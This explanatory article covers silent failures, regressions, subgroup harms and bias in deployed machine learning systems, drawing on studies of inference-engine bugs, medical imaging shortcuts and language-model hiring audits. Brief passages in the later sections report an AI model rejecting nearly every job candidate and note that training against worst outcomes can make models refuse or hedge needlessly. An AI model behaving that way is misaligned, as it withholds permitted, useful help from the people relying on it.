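# Detecting silent behavioural regressions and harmful failures in deployed machine learning systems

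## What is a behavioural failure, and how does it differ from a software bug?

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Some are classifiers, which sort or score cases to answer questions such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. Others are language models, which produce text in reply to text. Either kind can run for months without an error message or the other usual signs of broken software while it gives dangerous advice, treats one group of people worse than another, or works less well than it did before its last update. Work on detecting such failures draws on software testing and statistics.

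### How a system is trained, tested and served

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build large models. Developers collect and clean data, then train a network of simple connected units on billions or trillions of examples. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Developers then train the model again, on selected examples or with rewards for preferred outputs, to fit it to its intended use. A classifier usually goes through a shorter version of this process. For example, a bank might train one on old loans for which it has labels, the true outcomes against which it can score the classifier's outputs.

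Developers typically test the model on cases held back from training and count how many outputs are right. This is an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of cases outside live use. Its result is an average over the cases someone chose to include.

Users interact with a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Each answer depends on several layers of the system, starting with the model's weights. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Filters block some inputs and outputs, and routing software decides which of several models handles a request. The serving software, or inference engine, cuts the user's text into tokens (words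 or pieces of words), manages many requests at once on shared chips, runs the model to produce a reply token by token, and turns the tokens back into text. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in detail. A change in any layer can change the answers, even if the weights stay the same.

### Four terms and one chatbot

A functional bug is a departure of software from its specification, typically a crash or a wrong calculation. For example, a public agency's chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit might crash when a user pastes in an unusual character, leaving the user with a blank page.

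A behavioural failure is an output, or a pattern of outputs, that is harmful or unwanted even though every component of the software works as its engineers built it. For example, a chatbot tells a pensioner that the savings limit for a benefit is half the real figure, so the pensioner, who is eligible, never applies. This failure is also silent, because it raises no error or alarm and the server log shows a successful request.

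A behavioural failure can also be a pattern across many outputs. Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of English questions wrong and 20% of Thai questions wrong. It then serves Thai speakers badly as a subgroup (a definable part of the cases), even though each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake on its own.

Finally, the agency switches to a newer model, which gives wrong answers to questions about children who split their time between two homes. The old model handled these questions well. This is a regression, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. The terms overlap because they classify different things. The wrong answers about children with two homes are a behavioural failure, a silent failure and a regression. A crash introduced by an update is also a regression, but it isn't silent.

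### Why ordinary testing does not carry over

Software testing assumes that somebody can state what the program should do. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions from a customer's income and expenses with one that transcribes speech from an audio file. The tax function's documentation points to the section of the tax code that determines the result, so a developer can check the function against the law. The transcription function's description gives its purpose but does not define when a transcript is correct or good enough. According to Kästner, people use machine learning because they do not know how to specify such functions. The training code can therefore be free of bugs and the result still wrong, a point that *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes about learned behaviour in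 general.

The contrast is easy to overstate, since Kästner also notes that comprehensive, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. The benefits chatbot is partly specified. A rule book sets the savings limit, but no document defines how the chatbot should respond to a confused, half-finished question from someone facing eviction.

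Even with a good specification, the tester still has to decide whether a particular output meets it. Software engineers call whatever makes that decision the test oracle, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes the oracle problem as having no easy way, for many programs, to know the right answer in advance. A few worked examples are enough for the tax function. The chatbot may need a caseworker to read the whole conversation and check it against the rules, which is too expensive to do for every reply. A language model can do the judging for less money, but the tester then has to decide whether its judgements are right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* points out that an automatically written check may encode a written specification or only the model's guess, and that both kinds can have the same form.

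Randomness makes behavioural failures harder to test for. A language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. A tester who reruns a failed case and sees it pass has learned little. Switching off the random draw does not always make outputs repeatable. Liu and colleagues found 17 bug reports in which outputs still varied with the optimisation method or the computing environment after users had disabled every randomness setting.

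For these reasons many behavioural failures exist only as rates. Let q(x) be the share of cases of kind x, and p(x) the probability that the system's output for such a case is wrong. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ q(x) · p(x), summed over all kinds of case.

If 90% of the chatbot's questions are in English and 10% in Thai, the error rates above give F = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A typical functional bug has a p(x) of one, so the program crashes every time it receives the bad character. A behavioural failure may have a p(x) of a few per cent, which no single test can establish or rule out. Whether 3.8% counts as a failure depends on what error rate someone has decided to tolerate, and for which users.

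Repair also differs. A programmer can change a faulty line of code, and although the change sometimes breaks something else, the programmer can usually trace which other parts depend on that line. Retraining a model on its mistakes adjusts weights that also produce its correct answers, and a sentence added to a system prompt is included in every conversation. Kästner illustrates the difficulty with an invented transcription start-up. One customer complains that the model transcribes medical diagnoses wrongly with high confidence, another that its transcripts of African American vernacular are barely intelligible, and every problem the team fixes brings up three new ones. The team learns how the model is performing only when customers complain.

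It is often better to fix the system around the model than the model itself. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of the same book, treats every learned model as an unreliable function whose mistakes the rest of the system has to handle. It borrows Geoff Hulten's example of a toaster that uses machine learning to set the toasting time. More training data would make burnt toast rarer but not eliminate it, whereas a fixed maximum time or a thermal fuse prevents a fire. The agency could likewise have ordinary code insert the savings limit from an official table. But such safeguards work only for failures that somebody has anticipated, and they don't help when a chatbot's answers are slightly worse in Thai.

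### Bugs that look like bad answers

Many functional bugs give no obvious sign that anything is wrong. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of such bugs. A framework is a library of code for building and training neural networks, and a bug in one can spread to any application built on it. The researchers gathered 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the high-level interface of the TensorFlow framework. Three reviewers read them independently and kept those that described a real, reproducible and eventually fixed bug that did not stop the program. After they settled disagreements and removed duplicates, 77 remained.

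Wrong calculations were the largest group, at 29.9%, followed by wrong parameter settings (20.8%), misleading displayed messages (19.5%), and faults in saving and reloading a model (13%). The rest concerned wrong data shapes, slow running or excess memory use, and wrong model structure. The researchers also graded each bug on four levels, from a cosmetic display flaw to a change in the model's results, and 13 of the wrong calculations reached the top level. In one report, a user trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, saved it, and immediately reloaded it. Its accuracy was then 50%, which is chance level for two equally common categories, and no warning appeared. In another, the framework averaged the error over batches of unequal size as if they were equal and reported 9.5 instead of about 9.67, a difference that users would probably not notice by eye.

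Tambon and colleagues then surveyed 103 developers, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that raise errors or hang the program. "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway," one wrote about wrong parameter settings. The survey deserves modest weight because the researchers wrote to 4,187 addresses and also posted on Reddit, and developers with bad memories of silent bugs were perhaps more likely to reply. The 77 cases are also limited to bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, so the study describes what silent bugs look like but cannot establish how common they are.

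With large language models, much of the same trouble comes from the serving software. Liu and colleagues studied 929 bugs in five inference engines and found that crashes were the most common symptom, at 65%. Many of the other bugs still had obvious symptoms, such as replies full of garbled characters.

Bugs that leave the text fluent are harder to notice. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source engines, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard tests. One vLLM bug reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, without producing an error or warning. On a word problem about a sandwich order, a reference implementation of the same model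 reached the total of $29, while the faulty engine went through similarly tidy steps and reached $100. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they traced the fault to the code that controls how much of the preceding text the model takes into account. Such bugs also affect commercial services. In 2025, Anthropic found that serving bugs had degraded some of its Claude models' answers.

A functional bug and a behavioural failure can look identical to anyone who sees only the answers. The distinction still helps when searching for a cause, because serving software, unlike the chatbot's advice, has a fairly good oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. The engine should compute what the model's definition specifies, and a slower reference implementation can supply the correct intermediate values. Gu and colleagues automate this comparison. Their tool measures how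 far the engine's values lie from a high-precision reference run, and divides this by the distance that low-precision arithmetic alone produces in the reference. A ratio that jumps at some component and stays high points to a bug there. The tool found the cause at the first attempt in 80% of the real past cases tested.

About 19% of the root causes were accumulated rounding error, with no logical mistake in the code. Whether to call these bugs seems largely a matter of taste.

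### Present from launch, broken by an update, or overtaken by events

Failures also differ in when and why they began. A standing failure, such as a chatbot's worse performance in Thai, has been there since launch. A regression comes from a change to the system, such as new weights, an edited system prompt or a faster serving engine. A decline comes from a change in the world while the system stays the same.

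According to the formula for F, performance can decline in two ways. First, the mix of cases, q(x), can change. If the share of questions in Thai doubles to 20%, the chatbot's overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6%, even though it has not become worse in either language. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it now receives. Second, the correct answers can change. When the government raises the savings limit in April, a chatbot that still gives the March figure becomes wrong, and p(x) rises even though the output is the same.

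Each type of failure requires a different comparison. An operator can detect a regression by running the old and new versions on the same cases, against the same labels, and may be able to fix it by going back to the old version. This comparison cannot detect a standing failure, because both versions share it, or the decline after the April change, because the old version is just as out of date. To detect a decline, the operator has to score the same version on earlier and current cases, each against the answers that were right at the time. To detect a standing failure, the operator needs an outside standard, such as the error rate in English or a caseworker's judgement.

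Current cases come only from live use, so some of this work has to happen after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines post-deployment monitoring as any type of measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working operation. This definition includes even a canary release, in which a small share of traffic gets the new version first.

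Real cases do not always fit a single category, because a system can change the world it is later measured against. *From Models to Systems* gives the example of software that predicts more crime in a district that police already patrol too heavily. The prediction leads to more patrols and therefore more arrests, which become training data for the next version. The failure was there from the start, and both the additional arrests and the retraining make it worse. The system might even appear to get more accurate when its predictions are compared with recorded arrests.

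## How can high average accuracy coexist with severe harm?

Accuracy counts every case equally, so a system can do very badly on a small group of cases and still score well. The overall error rate is a weighted sum, E = Σ q_g · e_g, where q_g is subgroup g's share of the cases and e_g is its error rate.

Expected harm needs one more factor. If s_g is the average severity of an error in subgroup g, in whatever unit someone has chosen, the expected harm per case is

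H = Σ q_g · e_g · s_g.

A subgroup that makes up one case in a thousand can add at most 0.1 percentage points to E, even if the system gets every case in it wrong. Its contribution to H is not limited in this way, because an error can be a thousand times more harmful than a typical one.

### An update that fails emergencies

Suppose a health chatbot answers 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 999,000 are routine, and it answers 99% of them correctly. The other 1,000 are emergencies such as chest pain, and it answers 90% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 98.99%, but each day it fails 9,990 routine requests and 100 emergencies.

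An update then cuts emergency accuracy to 50%. Emergency failures rise from 100 to 500 a day, while overall accuracy falls only to 98.95%. On a test of 10,000 cases, chance alone would typically move the overall score by more than this drop.

The overall score can even go up. The table adds a second possible update, B, which worsens the emergency answers as much as the first but slightly improves the routine ones. The table's last column counts a routine failure as 1 unit of harm and an emergency failure as 100.

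| Version | Routine accuracy | Emergency accuracy | Overall accuracy | Emergency failures a day | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 99.0% | 90% | 98.99% | 100 | 19,990 |
| Update A | 99.0% | 50% | 98.95% | 500 | 59,990 |
| Update B | 99.2% | 50% | 99.15% | 500 | 57,992 |

Update B is the most accurate of the three, but it does almost three times as much harm as the old version. The weight of 100 is invented, but the reversal hardly depends on it. Compared with the old version, Update B has 1,998 fewer routine failures and 400 more emergency failures, so the old version is less harmful whenever an emergency failure is more than about five times as bad as a routine one. People can therefore agree to run the old version even if they disagree about whether the right ratio is 50 or 5,000.

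*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves a general version of this point for fine-tuned language models. Suppose a developer limits the average worsening on a set of safety prompts to μ and considers a worsening of more than τ on any one prompt unacceptable. A share α of the prompts can still become unacceptably worse as long as α · τ is less than μ. The proof puts that share of prompts just above τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With a limit of 0.05 and a threshold of 1, for example, just under 5% of prompts could become unacceptably worse. If improvements count as zero, the limit on the average does cap this share at μ/τ. But when emergencies are only 0.1% of the traffic, a 5% cap does not rule out unacceptable worsening on all of them.

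### The worst group and the worst few per cent

One remedy is to report the error rate of the worst subgroup, max e_g, alongside the average. In the chatbot example, this rate jumps from 10% to 50%, a change that is easy to notice. However, evaluators have to define the groups in advance and label each case by group, and the measure does not reflect a group's size or how much its errors matter.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share α of cases, where loss is a number for how bad each outcome is. It can be calculated without defining any groups. The measure comes from finance, where *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) used it to choose portfolios. It is useful in machine learning because it also covers groups nobody has thought of. Any group that makes up at least a share α of the cases has an average loss no higher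 than the CVaR at that level, as *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes this as a way to bound the worst-group loss when the groups are unknown.

CVaR adds nothing, though, if the loss only records whether an answer is right or wrong. When the error rate p is below α, CVaR equals p/α, which is just the error rate rescaled. For the worst 5% of the chatbot's requests, it would rise from 20.2% to 21.0% after update A. Weighting errors by severity helps only if the tail is also narrow enough. Average harm rises from 10.9 to 50.5 units over the worst 0.1% of requests (1,000 a day), compared with 0.4 to 1.2 over the worst 5%. The chatbot fails on only about 1% of requests, so the other 4% in the wider tail are harmless, and CVaR is just the average harm over all requests divided by 0.05. However, a narrow tail takes many more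 cases to estimate.

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied the measure to 11 language models, giving each one 901 socially sensitive prompts. They had three language models score the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, then combined the scores into one risk number per prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher average over the worst 5% of prompts (3.78 against 3.50).

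This is an example of a reversed ranking, but a weak one, because the worst 5% is only about 45 prompts and the difference may be noise. No other pair of models changes places. The abstract reports more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but the main results table contains no such pair. For these models and prompts, the average is a decent guide to the tail. The arithmetic shows that a system can still have a good average and a bad tail, so how far the two differ has to be measured for each system.

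### Coarse labels and shortcuts

One reason to expect errors to concentrate in small groups is that a single label often covers cases that differ in important ways. For example, "lung cancer" covers both solid and partly solid tumours. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called such unrecognised subgroups hidden stratification and looked for them in three collections of X-rays.

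In the first collection, a radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by location and appearance. An existing model had found 98.1% of them, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. It missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were among the 81 in the neck of the bone, although those made up only 13% of the total.

Poor labels can have the same effect. In a collection of limb X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative disease. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, and guessing gives 0.5. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the weaker performance was unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely an unexpected or urgent finding.

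A model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is a tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. It is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. When a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes, many of the missed cases had no drain. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually benign, so the model performed worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

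The drain is an example of a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the label in most training cases but isn't what the label means. Larger models have not eliminated this one. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose image models, six of them trained on medical images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each and examined results for the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. Of these cases, 77% had a chest drain, compared with 11% of the images without the disease. With a drain present, the two best-performing models found 96.7% and 95.6% of cases. Without one, all eight did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole network raised the figure for cases without a drain to 72.0% for one model and 58.6% for another. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports signs of the same shortcut in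 MedCLIP, another medical model, which gave higher confidence scores for pneumothorax to healthy images with a drain than to those without.

A hospital can check for chest drains only if someone has thought to look for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find hidden groups automatically, by clustering images according to the model's internal representation of them. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On the limb X-rays it mostly failed. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can miss such groups because training leads networks to discard irrelevant variation in their inputs, such as differences in how a machine took the image. Clinical records often omit those differences too.

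Checking only recorded characteristics tends to understate the damage. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) formalises this for any change that affects people differently. The average effect on the worst-affected 5% of people is always at least as bad as the average effect on the worst-affected 5% that an analyst can identify from recorded characteristics.

### Training that rewards the average

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied how this affects rare groups. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained to minimise average loss classified 97.3% of test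 images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the group where it did worst. When the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the smallest group, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

These networks had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images even in their worst group. In effect, they had memorised the rare images without learning much that carried over to new ones, which is hard to avoid when there are few examples to learn from.

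The researchers then added a penalty that stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Ordinary training now left some training images misclassified, disproportionately those in the rare groups, because 56 mistakes add little to an average over 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy on the test images fell to 21.3% for birds and 37.8% for faces, while average accuracy stayed at about 96%.

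Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so that examples from that group change the model more. By itself this did not help on the faces, because a network that fits every training image already has a low loss on every group. With the penalty added, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on birds and 86.7% on faces.

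Later work has mostly exposed this method's assumptions. It needs group labels during training, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these are often incomplete or unavailable in medical imaging. It also assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods.

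A model's uncertainty estimates can also be misleading for a rare group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right one about 90% of the time. In one Waterbirds experiment, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. As with accuracy, a small group has little effect on the average. If a group with 51% coverage makes up 2.5% of the images, 90% coverage on the rest gives 89% overall.

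Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap without retraining. It cut the difference in worst-group coverage between training methods from as much as 36 percentage points to at most 2.4. The fix is limited, because in a task with two possible labels, a prediction set that contains both expresses uncertainty but doesn't identify the bird.

### Right once, but not every time

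Besides concentrating in certain kinds of case, errors can concentrate in particular wordings of one question, or appear on only some attempts at it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every prompt six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of a family's four prompts four times.

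The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On the stricter consistency measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on consistency.

Any system that is sometimes wrong will be right 16 times in a row less often than it is right once, but this drop is smaller than random errors would cause. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, its single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would give about 70% for 16 attempts, but it scored 92.4%. Its failures are concentrated in a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all the models, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant failed, while the other three prompts together produced 11 failures, so an operator who tested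 only those three would have seen little sign of a problem.

Most wrong answers (73%) were errors of visual perception. In another 8%, the language model answered a familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, which seems similar to the chest drain failure.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores do not estimate everyday reliability. The exam measures how unevenly errors are distributed. Their severity would have to be measured separately, since an error such as miscounting mugs is harmless.

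### Every system has a worst case

Worst-group error is informative only for groups chosen beforehand for a good reason, such as the severity of the cases or, for groups of people, a claim to equal treatment. Every system has a worst case, so finding one proves little. Anyone who divides the cases finely enough will find a group with a 100% error rate, even if that group contains only a single failure.

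It also has to be compared with whatever would happen without the system. If a_g is the error rate of the alternative in subgroup g, and its errors are equally severe, then using the system changes expected harm by

Σ q_g · s_g · (e_g − a_g).

Suppose nurses on a telephone line handle 85% of emergencies correctly. A chatbot that handles 90% correctly would be an improvement over the nurses, but one that handles only 50% correctly would be a danger. If there is no telephone line, whether the chatbot helps depends on what people would do without advice. Someone who would have gone to hospital is worse off if the chatbot falsely reassures them, while someone who would have stayed at home may benefit even from a chatbot that is right half the time.

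People also do worse on some kinds of cases than others. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original prompt without tools. On the prompts that stayed in the exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, even though the researchers had kept only prompts that at least three of the four people solved. The researchers did not measure how consistently one person would answer all 16 times. People were most accurate on images and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks, while the models showed the reverse order. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists put a lot of effort into learning to recognise rare, dangerous and subtle disease. A model that matches them on average may therefore still be worse on life-threatening cases, so people and models have to be compared on each group of cases separately.

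Improving accuracy on the worst-performing group also usually lowers average accuracy. In the most thoroughly tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. On faces, worst-group accuracy rose 41 points and average accuracy fell two. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the severity weights. If bringing the chatbot's emergency accuracy back to 90% lowered its routine accuracy by one point, it would prevent 400 emergency failures a day but add 9,990 routine ones. That makes sense if an emergency failure is at least 25 times as bad as a routine one, which seems easy to accept when comparing chest pain with a question about opening hours, but would be harder to accept if the routine questions were about drug doses.

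Training a language model to avoid its worst outcomes may make it less useful by making it too cautious. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained on its worst outcomes will give more conservative responses. A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor would score very well on tail risk but be nearly useless. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that low risk in their results may reflect refusals to answer.

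The trade-off is not always this large. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that choosing how much training data to take from each subgroup improved results for the worst group without an explicit trade-off. But its average counts every group equally, so it is not the average that users would experience. An operator could also leave the model unchanged and add separate software that detects likely emergencies and shows the emergency number before the model answers, though this would cause some false alarms.

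## Why can bias not be seen in a single output?

Bias is a systematic difference in treatment between groups that their relevant circumstances do not justify, so finding it requires comparing outputs. A single biased decision often shows no sign of bias. When a system turns down one job applicant, gives one patient a middling risk score or picks one benefit claim for investigation, the decision may look reasonable because many other people get the same decision for good reasons. By contrast, a doctor can recognise a chatbot's wrong advice about chest pain by reading that advice alone.

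Reading a system's explanations does not solve this problem. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for signals of race and gender. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and female candidates. The decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning for these never mentioned either.

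### Error rates, calibration and paired inputs

One way to look for bias is to compare error rates by group. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it combines misses with false alarms, which flag people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a city uses a model to screen 1,000 benefit applications from each of two groups, and 100 applications in each group contain a serious error.

| | Group A | Group B |
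|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Faulty applications missed | 80 | 20 |
| Correct applications flagged (false alarms) | 20 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False alarm rate (out of 900 correct applications) | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct in both. But someone in group B who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to be investigated as someone in group A who did the same.

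*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) compared error rates by skin type and gender for three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard test sets, so an average over either set would have given the worst errors little weight. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in 2019, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not covered by the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

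For systems that produce a score, evaluators can also check calibration by group, meaning whether a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. For example, among applicants with a 30% risk score, 30% in each group should turn out to have made an error.

In a paired-input test, the tester submits the same case twice, changing only a name or another attribute, and counts how often the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, because two otherwise identical candidates should get the same one.

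Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, with a distinctively Black name on one profile and a distinctively White name on the other. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, made the same decision on both profiles in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it advanced only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a split. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is

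χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If names made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20. Here it is about 186, although hundreds of individual pairs differ in the opposite direction.

### Language models as recruiters, lenders and doctors

Newer models in the same audit did not repeat the pattern. Of the 13 released since 2024, nine favoured Black-named candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

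*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found bias in a similar direction across 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A system could therefore pass an audit for bias against women and Black candidates and still put disabled candidates at a disadvantage. In earlier experiments, human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black candidates and 41% fewer to disabled ones.

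Combining groups can also hide a gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues with over 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. In a comparison by race alone, these effects would partly cancel out.

Results also depend on what else is in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, which kept the racial gap in interview rates close to zero when the prompt was simple. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9%. Asking these three to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned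 when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet had rejected nearly everyone. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference. These models are now old, and even this "realistic" test generally left out detailed job descriptions, so the exact gaps matter less than how easily changes to the prompt produced and removed them.

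More context can also reduce bias. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral version and with 33 descriptions of the patient. The largest effect was on mental health referrals, which were 12.2 points less likely when the patient was a Black transgender woman than in the neutral version. Differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Perhaps a label influences the decision less when the model has relevant evidence, whereas a company's description of its culture provides no evidence about the candidate.

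The direction of medical bias isn't consistent either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an earlier study by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models given 1,000 emergency cases recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups.

A study of mortgage lending shows why auditors should look beyond a model's decision. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with the real neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied the original versions more often, by up to 20.6 points.

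The fourth, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, when it denied both versions of an application, it cited the catch-all reason "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. An applicant cannot easily contest a denial explained only as "other", or fix the problem behind it. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gaps in denials, and it made the gap in the use of "other" more widespread. The effects may be inflated, because the prompts contained no credit scores or savings and left the models with little other information. Matched neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income.

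### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

A paired test measures the effect of whatever the tester changes, so it can miss bias that comes from the outcome developers chose to predict. A comparison of error rates can miss it too. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex needs. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical histories. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores.

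The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. The two differ because the health system spends less on Black patients, who have less access to care. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need of help. Comparing its predictions with actual costs reveals no error for either person, because the check uses the same wrong target as the training.

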